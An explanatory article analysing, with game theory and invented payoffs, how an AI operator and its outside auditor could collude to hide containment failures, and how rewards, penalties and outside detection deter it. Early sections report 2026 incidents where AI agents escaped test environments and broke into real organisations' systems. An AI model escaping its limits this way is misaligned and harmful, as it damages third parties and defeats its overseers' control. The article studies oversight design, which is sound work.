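# Coalition-Proof Auditing: Detecting Operators and Auditors Who Collude to Hide Containment Failures

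## What does it mean for an operator and its auditor to hide a containment failure together?

Coalition-proof auditing is the design of inspections that still work when the auditor and the operator being inspected would both gain by hiding the result. The problem is familiar from financial accounting and tax collection. It also arises when a company operates an AI system that must stay within set limits and an outside auditor certifies that it has. If the system escapes those limits and only the operator and auditor know, an honest report may harm the operator greatly and benefit the auditor very little, so together they can do better by saying nothing.

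### The parties and the event

The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system and is responsible for containing it. The auditor is the outside party that inspects the operator and reports whether containment held. The principal is the party the audit is meant to serve, such as a regulator, an insurer or the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for third-party inspection of the leading AI companies, names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. They cannot check for themselves because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so the principal sees only the auditor's report.

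Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take the company's word. At the top level the auditor can rule out any material deception by the company, though they think the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Even the top level guards only against a company that deceives its auditor. To deal with auditors who join in the deception, they rely on independence rules and a new body that would audit the auditors.

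A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts or communicates outside the limits set for it. OpenAI's technical report describes one from July 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment cut off from the internet. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service for software packages, reached the public internet and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

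An escape counts as a containment failure whether or not the system intended it and however easy it was. But whether a system has escaped depends on what its limits were. CoSAI (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation through a booking interface it had permission to use. CoSAI classes this as a failure of authorisation rather than containment, because the agent never left the space it was allowed to act in. An auditor can only certify against limits that somebody has set. If the limits cover which interfaces an agent may call but not whose bookings it may change, a report of no containment failure would be true in the gym case.

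### Four routes to silence

A containment failure can go unreported because the auditor misses it, lacks access to the evidence, avoids looking, or finds it and agrees to stay silent. Only the last two can involve collusion. All four can look the same to the principal, because each can end in a report that mentions no failure.

An operator and an outside evaluator can both miss a containment failure without hiding anything, so a missed failure is not by itself evidence of collusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. The review found three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet while working in or with the test environment of Irregular, an evaluation partner, and had then broken into the systems of three real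 organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The earliest incidents dated from April and the review began on July 23, so both missed the open connection and its consequences for months. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests concealment. Irregular ran evaluations and did not certify containment for anyone, so the comparison with an auditor is imperfect.

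When an auditor lacks access, the operator alone is responsible. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they covered the period from July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined. An investigator who publishes such a restriction, as Greenblatt did, has hidden nothing, because readers know which weeks nobody outside the company examined.

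Avoidance is harder to classify, because an auditor can have its own reasons for not looking. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire government-licensed private regulators. Each regulator chooses between expensive, high-quality inspection and a cheap kind that, in the model, never detects anything. Without government intervention, regulators choose the cheap kind. A flat government fee per client doesn't change this, because regulators receive it however they inspect. Paying regulators only for the unsafe companies they catch also fails, because companies in the model can see how closely their regulator inspects before deciding how safely to behave. Companies with a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and never earns the bounty meant to cover its costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators in every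 case except when they fail to detect unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. The result is theoretical and uses no data on real auditors, but it shows that an auditor can have a financial reason to choose inspection that detects nothing, even without a bribe or conspiracy.

Avoidance becomes collusion when the operator gives something in return for it. The two may both understand that the auditor will leave certain logs unopened and that the operator will renew the contract on good terms. Neither has to say this, and the auditor can truthfully report that it found no failure.

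In agreed silence, the auditor already has evidence of the failure. The operator then offers a side contract, a private agreement that usually exchanges money or future business for the auditor's silence. Better instruments and wider access don't help at this point, because the auditor would withhold the extra evidence too. Whether the failure comes out depends on what the operator and the auditor each stand to gain or lose by telling. A small numerical example makes those stakes explicit.

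### A running example

The figures below are inventions in arbitrary units. They serve to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody has measured them.

1. A containment failure occurs. If the auditor discloses it, the operator loses G = 10 in fines, customers and delay. Hiding the failure is therefore worth 10 to the operator, before it counts the cost of doing so.
2. The auditor learns of the failure. It holds evidence that it can keep back but could not have forged.
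3. The operator may offer a bribe, b, in cash or in future work. This has no fixed value, because the two parties settle it between themselves.
4. The auditor makes its report. If it reports the failure, the principal pays it a reward of r = 4. If it certifies that containment held, it keeps the bribe.
5. Evidence from outside the pair may surface and expose a hidden failure, for instance because a victim notices the intrusion, as Hugging Face did. The probability of this is q = 0.05, or one in twenty. The operator then pays a penalty of F_O = 30 and the auditor a penalty of F_A = 10. The 30 is the operator's whole loss from exposure and takes the place of the 10 it would have lost through an honest report.

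| How it ends | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reports the failure | −10 | +4 |
| The auditor takes the bribe and nothing surfaces | −b | +b |
| The auditor takes the bribe and the failure surfaces | −30 − b | b − 10 |

The auditor learns of the failure at the second step of the sequence, so the sequence models an agreement to stay silent, not an auditor who avoids finding out. The reward r is the kind of bounty that Bova and colleagues distrust, and the example leaves open whether a reward of 4 would be enough to make an auditor look for failures. The penalty F_A is closer to what they recommend, but it falls on an auditor who knew of the failure, while theirs falls on one who should have known.

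The standard tool for predicting behaviour in such a situation is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can do better by changing only its own. Honest reporting, in which the operator offers nothing and the auditor reports every failure whatever it is offered, is a Nash equilibrium in the example. An auditor who alone switches to silence gives up the reward of 4 and takes on a one-in-twenty chance of losing 10, which is an expected loss of 0.5. An operator who alone switches to offering a bribe gains nothing, because the auditor reports anyway. Neither has a reason to change strategy alone, but the definition does not cover changes they make together.

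### The nearest existing work

A handful of searches in October 2026 turned up no work that analyses one operator and one auditor jointly concealing a containment failure. The closest is *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), which concerns "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to do a task. Some skills are malicious. The paper proposes a system called SIGIL, in which a developer submits a skill, at least five auditors examine it independently, and their reputation-weighted votes decide whether users can load it. An auditor who votes with the consensus earns a reward, and one who votes against it forfeits twice the base reward.

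The developer in this scheme may offer an auditor a bribe, but according to the analysis, honest submission and honest auditing together form the only Nash equilibrium. That result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the other nineteen auditors in the model vote truthfully, so a bribed vote never changes the verdict and the developer gains nothing by paying for it. The second is that the bribe is always smaller than the sum the auditor would forfeit. Neither assumption holds in the running example, where the only auditor's silence decides the outcome and the operator, with 10 at stake, has a strong reason to offer a large bribe. In simulations of groups of twenty auditors, up to 40 per cent of whom coordinated their dishonest votes, accuracy improved over the voting rounds as the dishonest auditors lost reputation, but honest auditors were in the majority throughout.

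SIGIL also uses three technologies that recur in proposals for auditing AI. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, even the smallest edit gives a different one, and it is infeasible to construct two files that share a string. SIGIL computes each skill's identifier by hashing its content together with the developer's identity, the previous version and the time, so any later change to the skill produces an identifier that doesn't match the original.

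A blockchain is a record that many independent computers keep copies of. New entries go in as blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, which breaks the link to every later block and makes the altered copy differ from all the others. CoSAI explains that a log that only accepts additions is hard to tamper with but still requires readers to trust whoever stores it, while chained hashes and independently published checkpoints let readers detect alterations without that trust. A blockchain is only one way to get this property. SIGIL's designers ran their registry on two blockchains, Ethereum's Sepolia test network and Solana, and on two stores that are not blockchains.

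A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and can hold money. The network's computers run it when its conditions are met. In SIGIL, smart contracts take the auditors' deposits, count the votes, pay rewards and collect forfeits, without an administrator who could withhold or redirect a payment.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who secretly act for the provider of a language model and send in fabricated statistics, so that a model which treats two demographic groups differently appears fair. In one test of a simple protocol with twenty honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to move the measured disparity from −0.23 into the range that counts as fair. This is full collusion between auditor and audited, but it hides a pattern in the model's answers. Any other auditor can measure that pattern again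 with its own questions, whereas a containment failure may be a single event in a log that one auditor saw once.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a game between an AI operator and an auditor over whether the operator has really removed particular data from a model. It assumes the auditor is socially responsible and values compliance for its own sake, so the auditor has no motive that a bribe could exploit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) covers collusion between AI agents, and it discusses using audits, some at random times, to disrupt their coordination. Much AI research uses "collusion" to mean this kind of coordination among AI agents, which can mislead readers looking for work on corrupt auditors.

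None of the 2026 incidents described above involved an auditor helping an AI developer hide a containment failure. This is weak evidence about how often such collusion happens, because successful collusion would leave no public trace. An analysis therefore has to draw on other fields. Economists have modeled supervisors who strike private deals with the parties they supervise at the principal's expense. Field studies of auditors in other industries provide evidence of how inspectors behave when the firms they inspect choose and pay them. Research on cryptographic record-keeping helps establish which traces of an event neither party could later alter.

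## Why is a Nash equilibrium not enough, and what does coalition-proofness add?

Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium in the running example, but the operator and auditor can talk before the auditor reports and change both strategies at once. A strong Nash equilibrium withstands every joint change that would benefit everyone making it, while a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium has to withstand only those that the parties would then stick to. Honest reporting is not a strong Nash equilibrium, but it is coalition-proof as long as the operator and auditor deal with each other only once.

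### The bribes that suit both parties

An auditor who stays silent loses the reward r = 4 and faces an expected penalty of qF_A = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it gains from any bribe above 4.5. The operator saves G = 10 but faces an expected penalty of qF_O = 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so it gains from any bribe below 8.5. Any bribe between r + qF_A = 4.5 and G − qF_O = 8.5 therefore leaves both better off than honest reporting does.

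With a bribe of 6, for instance, the auditor expects 5.5 instead of 4, and the operator expects to lose 7.5 instead of 10. Their combined gain is 4 for any bribe in the range, and the size of the bribe only determines how they split it.

### Strong Nash equilibrium

Strong Nash equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, covers joint changes of this kind. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates the definition. A set of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition, meaning any group of players, can raise the payoff of every one of its members by switching strategies while everybody outside the group plays as before. In symbols, let N be the set of players, s their strategies and u_i(s) the payoff to player i. Then s is a strong equilibrium if there is no coalition S with alternative strategies t_S such that

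u_i(t_S, s_−S) > u_i(s) for every i in S,

where s_−S stands for the unchanged strategies of the players outside S.

A coalition can have a single member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be strong. In the running example, the operator and auditor both gain if they jointly switch to trading a bribe of 6 for silence, so honest reporting is not a strong equilibrium. The principal's losses don't change this, because only the payoffs of the players who switch count.

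This test counts the bribe as a successful deviation without checking whether the two parties would go through with it. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, illustrate the problem with the prisoners' dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but it is not a strong one, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Either player would then break the agreement to cooperate, so Moreno and Wooders argue that this agreement should not count against mutual defection.

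The running example has the same structure. The table gives expected payoffs, with the operator's first, when the bribe is 6 and neither party can bind the other.

| | Auditor reports | Auditor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays nothing | −10, +4 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| Operator pays 6 | −16, +10 | −7.5, +5.5 |

The operator and the auditor both prefer the bottom right cell to the top left. But whatever the other does, the operator gains 6 by not paying and the auditor gains 4.5 by reporting.

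### Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, defined coalition-proof Nash equilibrium for situations where players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. In these situations, an agreement is meaningful only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that the parties would keep to it without outside force. Every self-enforcing agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing because a group of players can agree to switch to strategies that are better for them and that they would also keep to.

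The definition is recursive. It starts with one-player games and builds up to larger ones, using the answer for smaller groups to judge the deviations open to larger groups. Moreno and Wooders's version has three parts. Here Γ(S, s) is the smaller game that the members of S play among themselves when everyone outside S sticks to s.

1. In a game with one player, s is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest payoff available: u_1(s) ≥ u_1(t) for every alternative t.
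2. In a game with more than one player, s is self-enforcing if, for every coalition S smaller than the full set N, the strategies s_S are coalition-proof in Γ(S, s).
3. In such a game, s is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing t gives every player more, that is, u_i(t) > u_i(s) for all i in N.

With two players, the only smaller coalitions are the individual players, so "self-enforcing" just means "Nash equilibrium". A coalition-proof equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium for which no other Nash equilibrium would make both players better off.

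To overturn honest reporting, the operator and auditor would therefore need another Nash equilibrium that both prefer. No such equilibrium exists in a single round, whenever the operator pays. If the operator pays in advance, the auditor already has the money when it decides what to report, so it gains 4.5 by reporting the failure, however large the bribe. If the operator promises to pay after the auditor certifies containment, the operator gains by keeping the money once it has the certificate, so an auditor who foresees this reports the failure. Splitting the payment doesn't help, because the operator would withhold the later part and the auditor would report the failure despite the earlier one.

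The auditor might try to secure a late payment by threatening to disclose the failure if the operator doesn't pay. But the operator has little reason to believe the threat, because after issuing a false certificate, the auditor would face a penalty of 10 for disclosing the failure, compared with an expected penalty of 0.5 for keeping quiet.

Honest reporting is therefore coalition-proof in a single round. Moreno and Wooders prove more generally that if repeatedly removing strategies that always do worse than some alternative leaves a single outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. The game in the table above meets this condition.

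The result depends on the auditor being able to report the failure and keep the bribe. Suppose the principal tries to stop auditors from profiting from bribes by confiscating the bribe whenever the auditor reports. An auditor who has taken a bribe of 6 in advance then ends up with 4 if it reports and expects 5.5 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. The operator can therefore safely pay in advance, and honest reporting is no longer coalition-proof.

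### When a third player matters

With three or more players, there may be no coalition-proof equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders show this with a three-player version of matching pennies, which can be restated as an audit. An operator and an auditor each choose one of two logs to tamper with, and the principal chooses one to inspect. The tampering works only if both choose the same log and the principal inspects the other. In that case, the operator and auditor win 1 each and the principal loses 2. Otherwise, the operator and auditor lose 1 each and the principal wins 2.

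In one Nash equilibrium, all three players choose log A. The operator and auditor are caught, but neither can escape by switching alone, because they would then be tampering with different logs. If they switch to log B together, both get the highest payoff in the game and neither wants to switch back, so the equilibrium is not coalition-proof. The equilibrium in which all three choose log B fails for the same reason. In the only other equilibrium, everyone chooses at random, and the operator and auditor each have an expected payoff of -0.5. They can raise it to zero by agreeing on one log, so this equilibrium fails too.

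The game does have a coalition-proof agreement if the operator and auditor can randomise together, which the 1987 definition does not allow. They toss one coin in private and both tamper with the log it picks, while the principal inspects a log at random. Moreno and Wooders extend the definition to cover such coordinated choices and show that this is the game's only coalition-proof agreement. A principal who assumes that the operator and auditor randomise separately would underestimate how often they succeed.

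*Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* identifies another limit of the 1987 definition, which tests a deviation only against further deviations by members of the deviating group. The definition leaves out the possibility that a member breaks the agreement by winning over somebody outside the group. This has no effect when the operator and its auditor are the only players, but it could matter once there is a second auditor, whom the first might persuade to join a different deal.

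### How repeat business repairs the deal

An auditor usually hopes to work for the same client again, and the operator can make rehiring depend on the auditor's silence. Suppose the audit contract is worth 1 a year more to the auditor than what it could earn elsewhere (another invented figure), and the auditor values a payment due next year at 0.9 of the same payment today. From next year on, the contract is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which sums to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

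Reporting the failure is worth 4.5 more to the auditor than silence, as before. But if the operator drops an auditor who reports and renews one who doesn't, an auditor who reports also loses a contract worth 9. Silence is then better by 4.5, even though nobody has paid a bribe. A silent auditor who is exposed might lose the contract too, but a one-in-twenty chance of losing 9 reduces the advantage of silence by only 0.45.

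The operator also has no reason to break the deal. If it has to hire an auditor every year and rivals charge the same fee, renewing the silent auditor costs it nothing extra. Silence in return for renewal is then a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and both parties prefer it to honest reporting. Honest reporting is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer coalition-proof. The parties don't need to discuss the deal, as long as the auditor understands that it won't be renewed if it reports.

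Whether an auditor reports the failure depends on how long they expect to keep the client. Six more years of the contract are worth about 4.2 today, and seven are worth about 4.7. An auditor who can stay for at most six more years therefore reports the failure, while one who expects at least seven keeps quiet. If the contract has no fixed end, the auditor keeps quiet whenever it is worth more than 0.5 a year.

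Cash bribes are harder to sustain through repetition. Suppose the operator pays b after each false certificate, and the auditor responds to a missed payment by reporting every later failure. If the chance of a failure in any year is p, breaking the promise saves the operator b now and costs it an expected 9p(8.5 − b) in later years, using the same discount. The auditor won't accept less than 4.5, and the operator will keep paying that much only if p is at least 0.125, or one failure every eight years on average. If the operator's system rarely escapes, the auditor therefore has little reason to trust its promise to pay, whereas renewal works even if no further failure happens.

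In the bribery case, the auditor's threat to report honestly after a missed payment has another weakness, because both parties would do better to resume the bribes. For games with several stages, a stricter concept called perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium requires the parties' planned behaviour at every later stage to be coalition-proof as well. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies these concepts to problems that include cooperation over a limited number of rounds. A punishment that both parties would rather call off fails the stricter standard. The operator's threat to replace an auditor who reports is more believable, because the operator can hire a rival on the same terms and gains nothing by taking the old auditor back.

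Aumann studied the extreme case, an endless series of plays in which each player cares only about its average payoff. He showed that the strong equilibria of the series give the same payoffs as the points of a single play that he called "acceptable". A point is acceptable if, for any coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more than they get at that point.

Suppose a failure occurs in every round of the running example, and replace the chance of exposure with its expected cost. Honest reporting is not acceptable, because the operator and auditor can do better together and there are no other players to stop them. Silence at any bribe between 4.5 and 8.5 is acceptable. The auditor can hold the operator to a loss of 10 by reporting, and the operator can hold the auditor to a gain of 4 by paying nothing, so neither can do better alone. If both are patient enough,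 they can sustain the same range of bribes as with an enforceable contract.

### What a proof about one auditor covers

SIGIL, the scheme in which groups of auditors vote on skills for AI agents, shows how much a proof's result depends on which deviations it considers. The proof in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* assumes that the other nineteen auditors vote truthfully and that any bribe is smaller than S, the amount the bribed auditor would forfeit.

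Under those assumptions, even the developer and the bribed auditor together have nothing to gain, so the proof covers that pair, but it does not cover a coalition large enough to change the verdict. In the paper's suggested configuration, a skill passes when auditors with at least 60 per cent of the voting reputation call it safe. Suppose twenty auditors have equal reputations and thirteen of them agree to approve a malicious skill. Their votes now form the consensus, so the scheme rewards them and takes forfeits from the seven honest auditors. If one of the thirteen votes honestly, the other twelve still meet the 60 per cent threshold and the honest voter forfeits S. No member gains by breaking the agreement alone, so a bribe is needed only to set it up.

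SIGIL allows a later audit to overturn the verdict, after which those who approved the skill forfeit S and the dissenters share 40 per cent of the proceeds. This makes joining the thirteen less attractive, but a member who joins only risks losing S later, while a dissenter loses it at once and may recover part of it if the verdict changes.

The paper examines auditor collusion separately, in its simulations where up to 40 per cent of auditors are dishonest and coordinate with each other. If reputations are equal, eight dishonest auditors out of twenty cannot reach a 60 per cent threshold, so we can learn little from these runs about a group of thirteen. Another simulation uses committees of five to test how often dishonest newcomers get a malicious skill approved. With 40 per cent of auditors dishonest, this happened in 0.84 per cent of trials when newcomers started with a tenth of the maximum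 reputation, and in 7.89 per cent when they started with four tenths.

Low starting reputations therefore protect SIGIL well against newcomers, but less well against established auditors who begin to sell their votes. If dishonest auditors had the same reputation as honest ones, three on a committee of five would be enough to approve a skill. If each seat had a 40 per cent chance of going to a dishonest auditor, about 32 per cent of committees would have at least three.

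The paper also tracks auditors' balances over 600 rounds, in which a correct vote earns 0.56 token credits, SIGIL's currency, and an incorrect one costs 1.12. Dishonest auditors who voted wrongly in half their rounds fell from 100 credits to about 35, while fully honest ones rose to about 189. These balances exclude bribes. A bribe of more than 1.68 credits per false vote would cover both the lost reward and the forfeit, so the simulation shows that dishonesty loses money only in the absence of a large enough bribe.

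### Which test fits which setting

Coalition-proofness is the right test when the operator and auditor cannot enforce each other's promises. The clearest case is a single engagement with no prospect of further work, where neither has a reason to keep its promises. If they expect to work together again, the test has to cover the whole relationship, because testing one year at a time would miss the value of renewal, which keeps the auditor quiet in the example.

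Collusion-proofness is the right test when side contracts are binding. In the running example, any bribe between 4.5 and 8.5 would then work even in a single round, so honest reporting is not collusion-proof. The principal would have to change the rewards, the penalties or the chance of detection until no bribe suited both parties.

Side contracts can bind the operator and auditor even if no court would enforce an openly corrupt one. A smart contract might hold the bribe and release it automatically. An ordinary confidentiality clause could also give an auditor paid in advance a reason to stay silent, if it let the operator claim more than 4.5 in damages when the auditor reported a failure to the principal, and a court upheld it. A principal that relies on the two parties' distrust of each other therefore needs to know what else they have signed. If it cannot find out, or if the auditor depends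 on the operator for years of future work, collusion-proofness is the safer standard.

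## How large must rewards, penalties and outside detection be to make collusion unprofitable?

An audit withstands enforceable side contracts if the operator and auditor together gain nothing by hiding a failure. In the running example, the reward for reporting plus the expected penalties for silence must at least equal the operator's gain from hiding the failure. They currently total 4 + 2 = 6, while the operator gains 10. This way of sizing incentives goes back to a model the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986.

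### Tirole's three-tier model

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of the model, analyses three-tier organisations, in which a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. One of its examples is a company that sends an auditor into a firm it is taking over. In an AI audit, the operator is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor.

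Paying the supervisor a fixed wage works if the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the party it supervises, because the supervisor then has no reason to lie. If payments can be hidden, a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse a bribe. In an extreme case from Tirole, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can report fewer than he found, while the principal sees only that the goods arrived. The engineer's reports are then worthless, and the principal does better not to hire him. In the running example, an auditor on a flat fee would lose no reward by staying silent, so any bribe above its expected penalty of 0.5 would be enough to buy its silence.

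The 1986 version specifies more precisely what each party knows. The agent's output depends on its effort and its productivity, which the agent knows. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of that productivity, and the agent knows whether it has. The principal sees only the output and the supervisor's report. The proof is hard information, meaning the supervisor can hide it but can't forge it. Events happen in this order:

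1. The principal offers a main contract that sets everyone's pay according to the output and the report.
2. The agent learns its productivity, and the supervisor finds proof of it or finds nothing.
3. The agent chooses how hard to work, and the output appears.
4. The supervisor presents its proof or claims to have none.
5. The principal pays according to the main contract.

Once the main contract is in place, the agent and supervisor can secretly agree that the agent will pay the supervisor for a particular report. Tirole assumes that they can enforce this side contract. They can gain from it when the agent is highly productive and the supervisor can prove this. If the supervisor withholds the proof, the agent can pass for a less productive one and earn the same pay with less effort.

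### Why the principal can plan for no collusion

Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only main contracts under which the agent and supervisor cannot gain from a side contract, a result known as the collusion-proofness principle. If a main contract leads to a bribe, the principal can replace it with one that directly gives the agent and supervisor what each would have had after the bribe. They had already chosen the best side deal available, so they can't improve on the new contract by colluding.

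In the running example, a bribe of 6 leaves the operator with an expected loss of 7.5 and the auditor with an expected gain of 5.5. The principal could instead charge the operator 7.5 for a disclosed failure and pay the auditor 5.5 for reporting it. If all the losses in the example were fines, the principal would collect 2 on average either way, but under the new contract it would also learn about the failure.

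The argument assumes that the principal can set both parties' final payoffs. But part of the operator's loss from disclosure comes from customers leaving, which no regulator can reduce by rewriting a contract. To reduce the operator's loss from 10 to 7.5, the principal might have to compensate the operator for a failure the operator was responsible for preventing, which few regulators could defend.

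The principal also has to know how tempting a bribe would be. Suppose nine auditors in ten would report a failure without any reward, the tenth would take a bribe to hide it, and the principal can't tell them apart. Stopping the tenth needs a reward of 8, but the principal would have to pay that for every reported failure. If a hidden failure costs the principal 50 (an invented figure), tolerating the corrupt auditor costs an average of 5 per failure, so the cheapest contract allows some collusion.

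Even when the principle holds, the threat of collusion can be expensive. Tirole found that the threat does no damage if the supervisor is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average income, but makes the supervisor useless if it can't tolerate any risk. Suppose a failure happens in one year out of five. Raising the reward from 4 to 8 then costs the principal an average of 0.8 a year, which it can recover by cutting the auditor's annual fee by the same amount. A risk-neutral auditor accepts this, but a cautious one asks for extra pay because less of its income is certain. Tirole also notes that counting cases of collusion understates its effect, because organisations restrict their incentive schemes to prevent it.

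Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, reached a result more favourable to the principal. The threat of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs if the supervisor's information is hard and concerns the agent's effort, which the agent chooses, rather than its productivity. An AI audit only partly meets these conditions. A network log may be hard evidence that a system escaped, but it doesn't establish how much effort the operator put into containment, because a system can escape despite every reasonable precaution.

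### The deterrence condition

If the auditor reports the failure, the pair ends up with r − G. If they hide it, the bribe only moves money between them, so the pair ends up with −q(F_O + F_A). Collusion is therefore unprofitable when r − G is at least as large as −q(F_O + F_A), or

r + q(F_O + F_A) ≥ G.

The two penalties add up to 40. With no reward, q has to reach 10/40 = 0.25 for the pair to gain nothing by colluding. With the reward of 4, it has to reach 6/40 = 0.15, which is three times the example's value of 0.05. If the principal can't improve outside detection, it can double the reward to 8 or triple the combined penalties to 120.

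How the principal divides the penalties between the operator and the auditor doesn't affect whether collusion is profitable. Moving 10 of the operator's penalty to the auditor raises both the smallest bribe the auditor will accept and the largest bribe the operator will pay by 0.5.

If nothing outside the pair can expose a hidden failure, q is zero and penalties of any size are useless. Only the reward then deters collusion, and it has to match the operator's full gain of 10.

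The principal can also reduce G by making honest disclosure less costly for the operator. Tirole expects organisations that fear collusion to limit how much depends on a supervisor's report. If disclosure cost the operator 6 instead of 10, the example's reward and penalties would be just enough. But fining disclosed failures less heavily also gives the operator less reason to prevent them.

The penalty needed to deter collusion depends on whether a party that is caught also loses what it gained by hiding the truth. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for making companies in a supply chain accountable, gives a condition for each case. Suppose a party gains g by lying and has a probability p of being caught and losing a deposit S. If it also loses the gain when caught, S must exceed g(1 − p)/p. If it keeps the gain, S must exceed g/p, which is twice as much when p is 0.5. The paper treats the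 larger figure as the safer one to design for.

The running example uses the equivalent of the larger figure, because the operator's penalty of 30 replaces the 10 it would have lost by disclosing the failure. If an exposed operator lost 30 on top of that 10, the pair would have 50 at stake and the threshold without a reward would fall to 0.2.

### Penalties that nobody can collect

A penalty has no effect beyond what the offender can pay. Suppose the operator's fine is 30 but it would go bankrupt after paying 10. The pair then risks losing only 20, and without a reward, q has to reach 0.5 to make collusion unprofitable. Raising the operator's fine from 30 to 300 would not lower that threshold.

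| What happens if a hidden failure comes out | The pair's total loss | q needed with no reward | q needed with r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator loses 30, auditor loses 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Operator also loses the original 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Operator can pay only 10 of its 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

### Bribes that lose value on the way

The deterrence condition assumes that the auditor receives everything the operator pays. But hiding money usually costs something, for instance because it has to pass through an intermediary. If half of each bribe is lost this way, the operator will still pay at most 8.5, but the auditor will receive at most 4.25. The auditor needs at least 4.5, so the deal fails even though the deterrence condition doesn't hold.

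When hiding a bribe uses up part of its value, it matters who bears the penalties. If the auditor bore all 40, it would need a bribe of 6, but the operator could deliver at most 5. If the operator bore all 40, the auditor would need 4, which is exactly what the operator could deliver. A principal that expects bribes to be expensive to hide should therefore put more of the penalty on the auditor, as long as the auditor can pay.

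Relying on this protection would be risky, because colluders can avoid cash. Tirole argues that most hidden transfers are favours, since the principal could use a cash payment as evidence of collusion. Defence contractors, for example, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. The principal may see the appointment and still be unable to prove collusion, because the contractor can say it hired the official for their talent. Renewing an audit contract, which was enough to keep the auditor silent in the repeated version of the example, also loses no value through concealment.

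### Rewards that pay for invented failures

Large rewards can also make it profitable for the operator and auditor to invent failures. Suppose the principal pays the auditor 12 for every reported failure without checking the reports, and an invented failure costs the operator 10. If the auditor passes a little over 10 of its reward to the operator, both profit.

The reward in the example must therefore be at least 8 to make hiding a real failure unprofitable, and at most 10 to make inventing one unprofitable. The width of this range equals the expected penalties, q(F_O + F_A) = 2. Without outside detection, the range shrinks to a single point, so the principal would need to know the operator's loss exactly to set the reward.

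When failures vary in seriousness, a fixed reward can make it profitable to invent minor ones. If the operator loses 3 by disclosing a minor failure and the auditor's reward is 8, the operator and auditor together gain 5 by inventing one. The principal could link the reward to the operator's loss, but it would have to estimate that loss case by case.

Checking the evidence before paying a reward stops the operator and auditor from forging reports. They can still stage a failure by having the operator let a system make a small but real escape, which the auditor then reports with authentic logs. A principal that offers large rewards therefore has to investigate how a failure came about as well as whether it happened.

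### Soft information

The running example assumes hard evidence, but much of what an auditor reports is softer. For instance, whether a safeguard is adequate is partly a matter of judgement, and the principal has no document that would settle it.

Suppose the auditor can report a failure or a clean result regardless of what happened, and no outside evidence exists. The pair gets r − G from reporting a failure and zero from reporting a clean result, whether or not the system escaped. If r is below G, the pair always reports a clean result, and if r is above G, it always reports a failure, so the principal learns nothing from the report. Outside evidence restores some of the audit's value, because a false clean report then carries an expected penalty that a true one doesn't.

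Soft information also lets the auditor extort an innocent operator. An auditor that earns 4 for any reported failure can demand payment for not inventing one, and the operator would pay up to 10 to avoid the report. A larger reward makes the extortion worse, because the auditor won't accept less than it could earn from a false report.

In economic models where the colluding parties share all their information, a supervisor's soft information is also worthless to the principal. It can have some value if the supervisor is risk-averse and the parties keep secrets from each other, because this makes it harder for them to agree on a bribe.

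### Collusion before the audit

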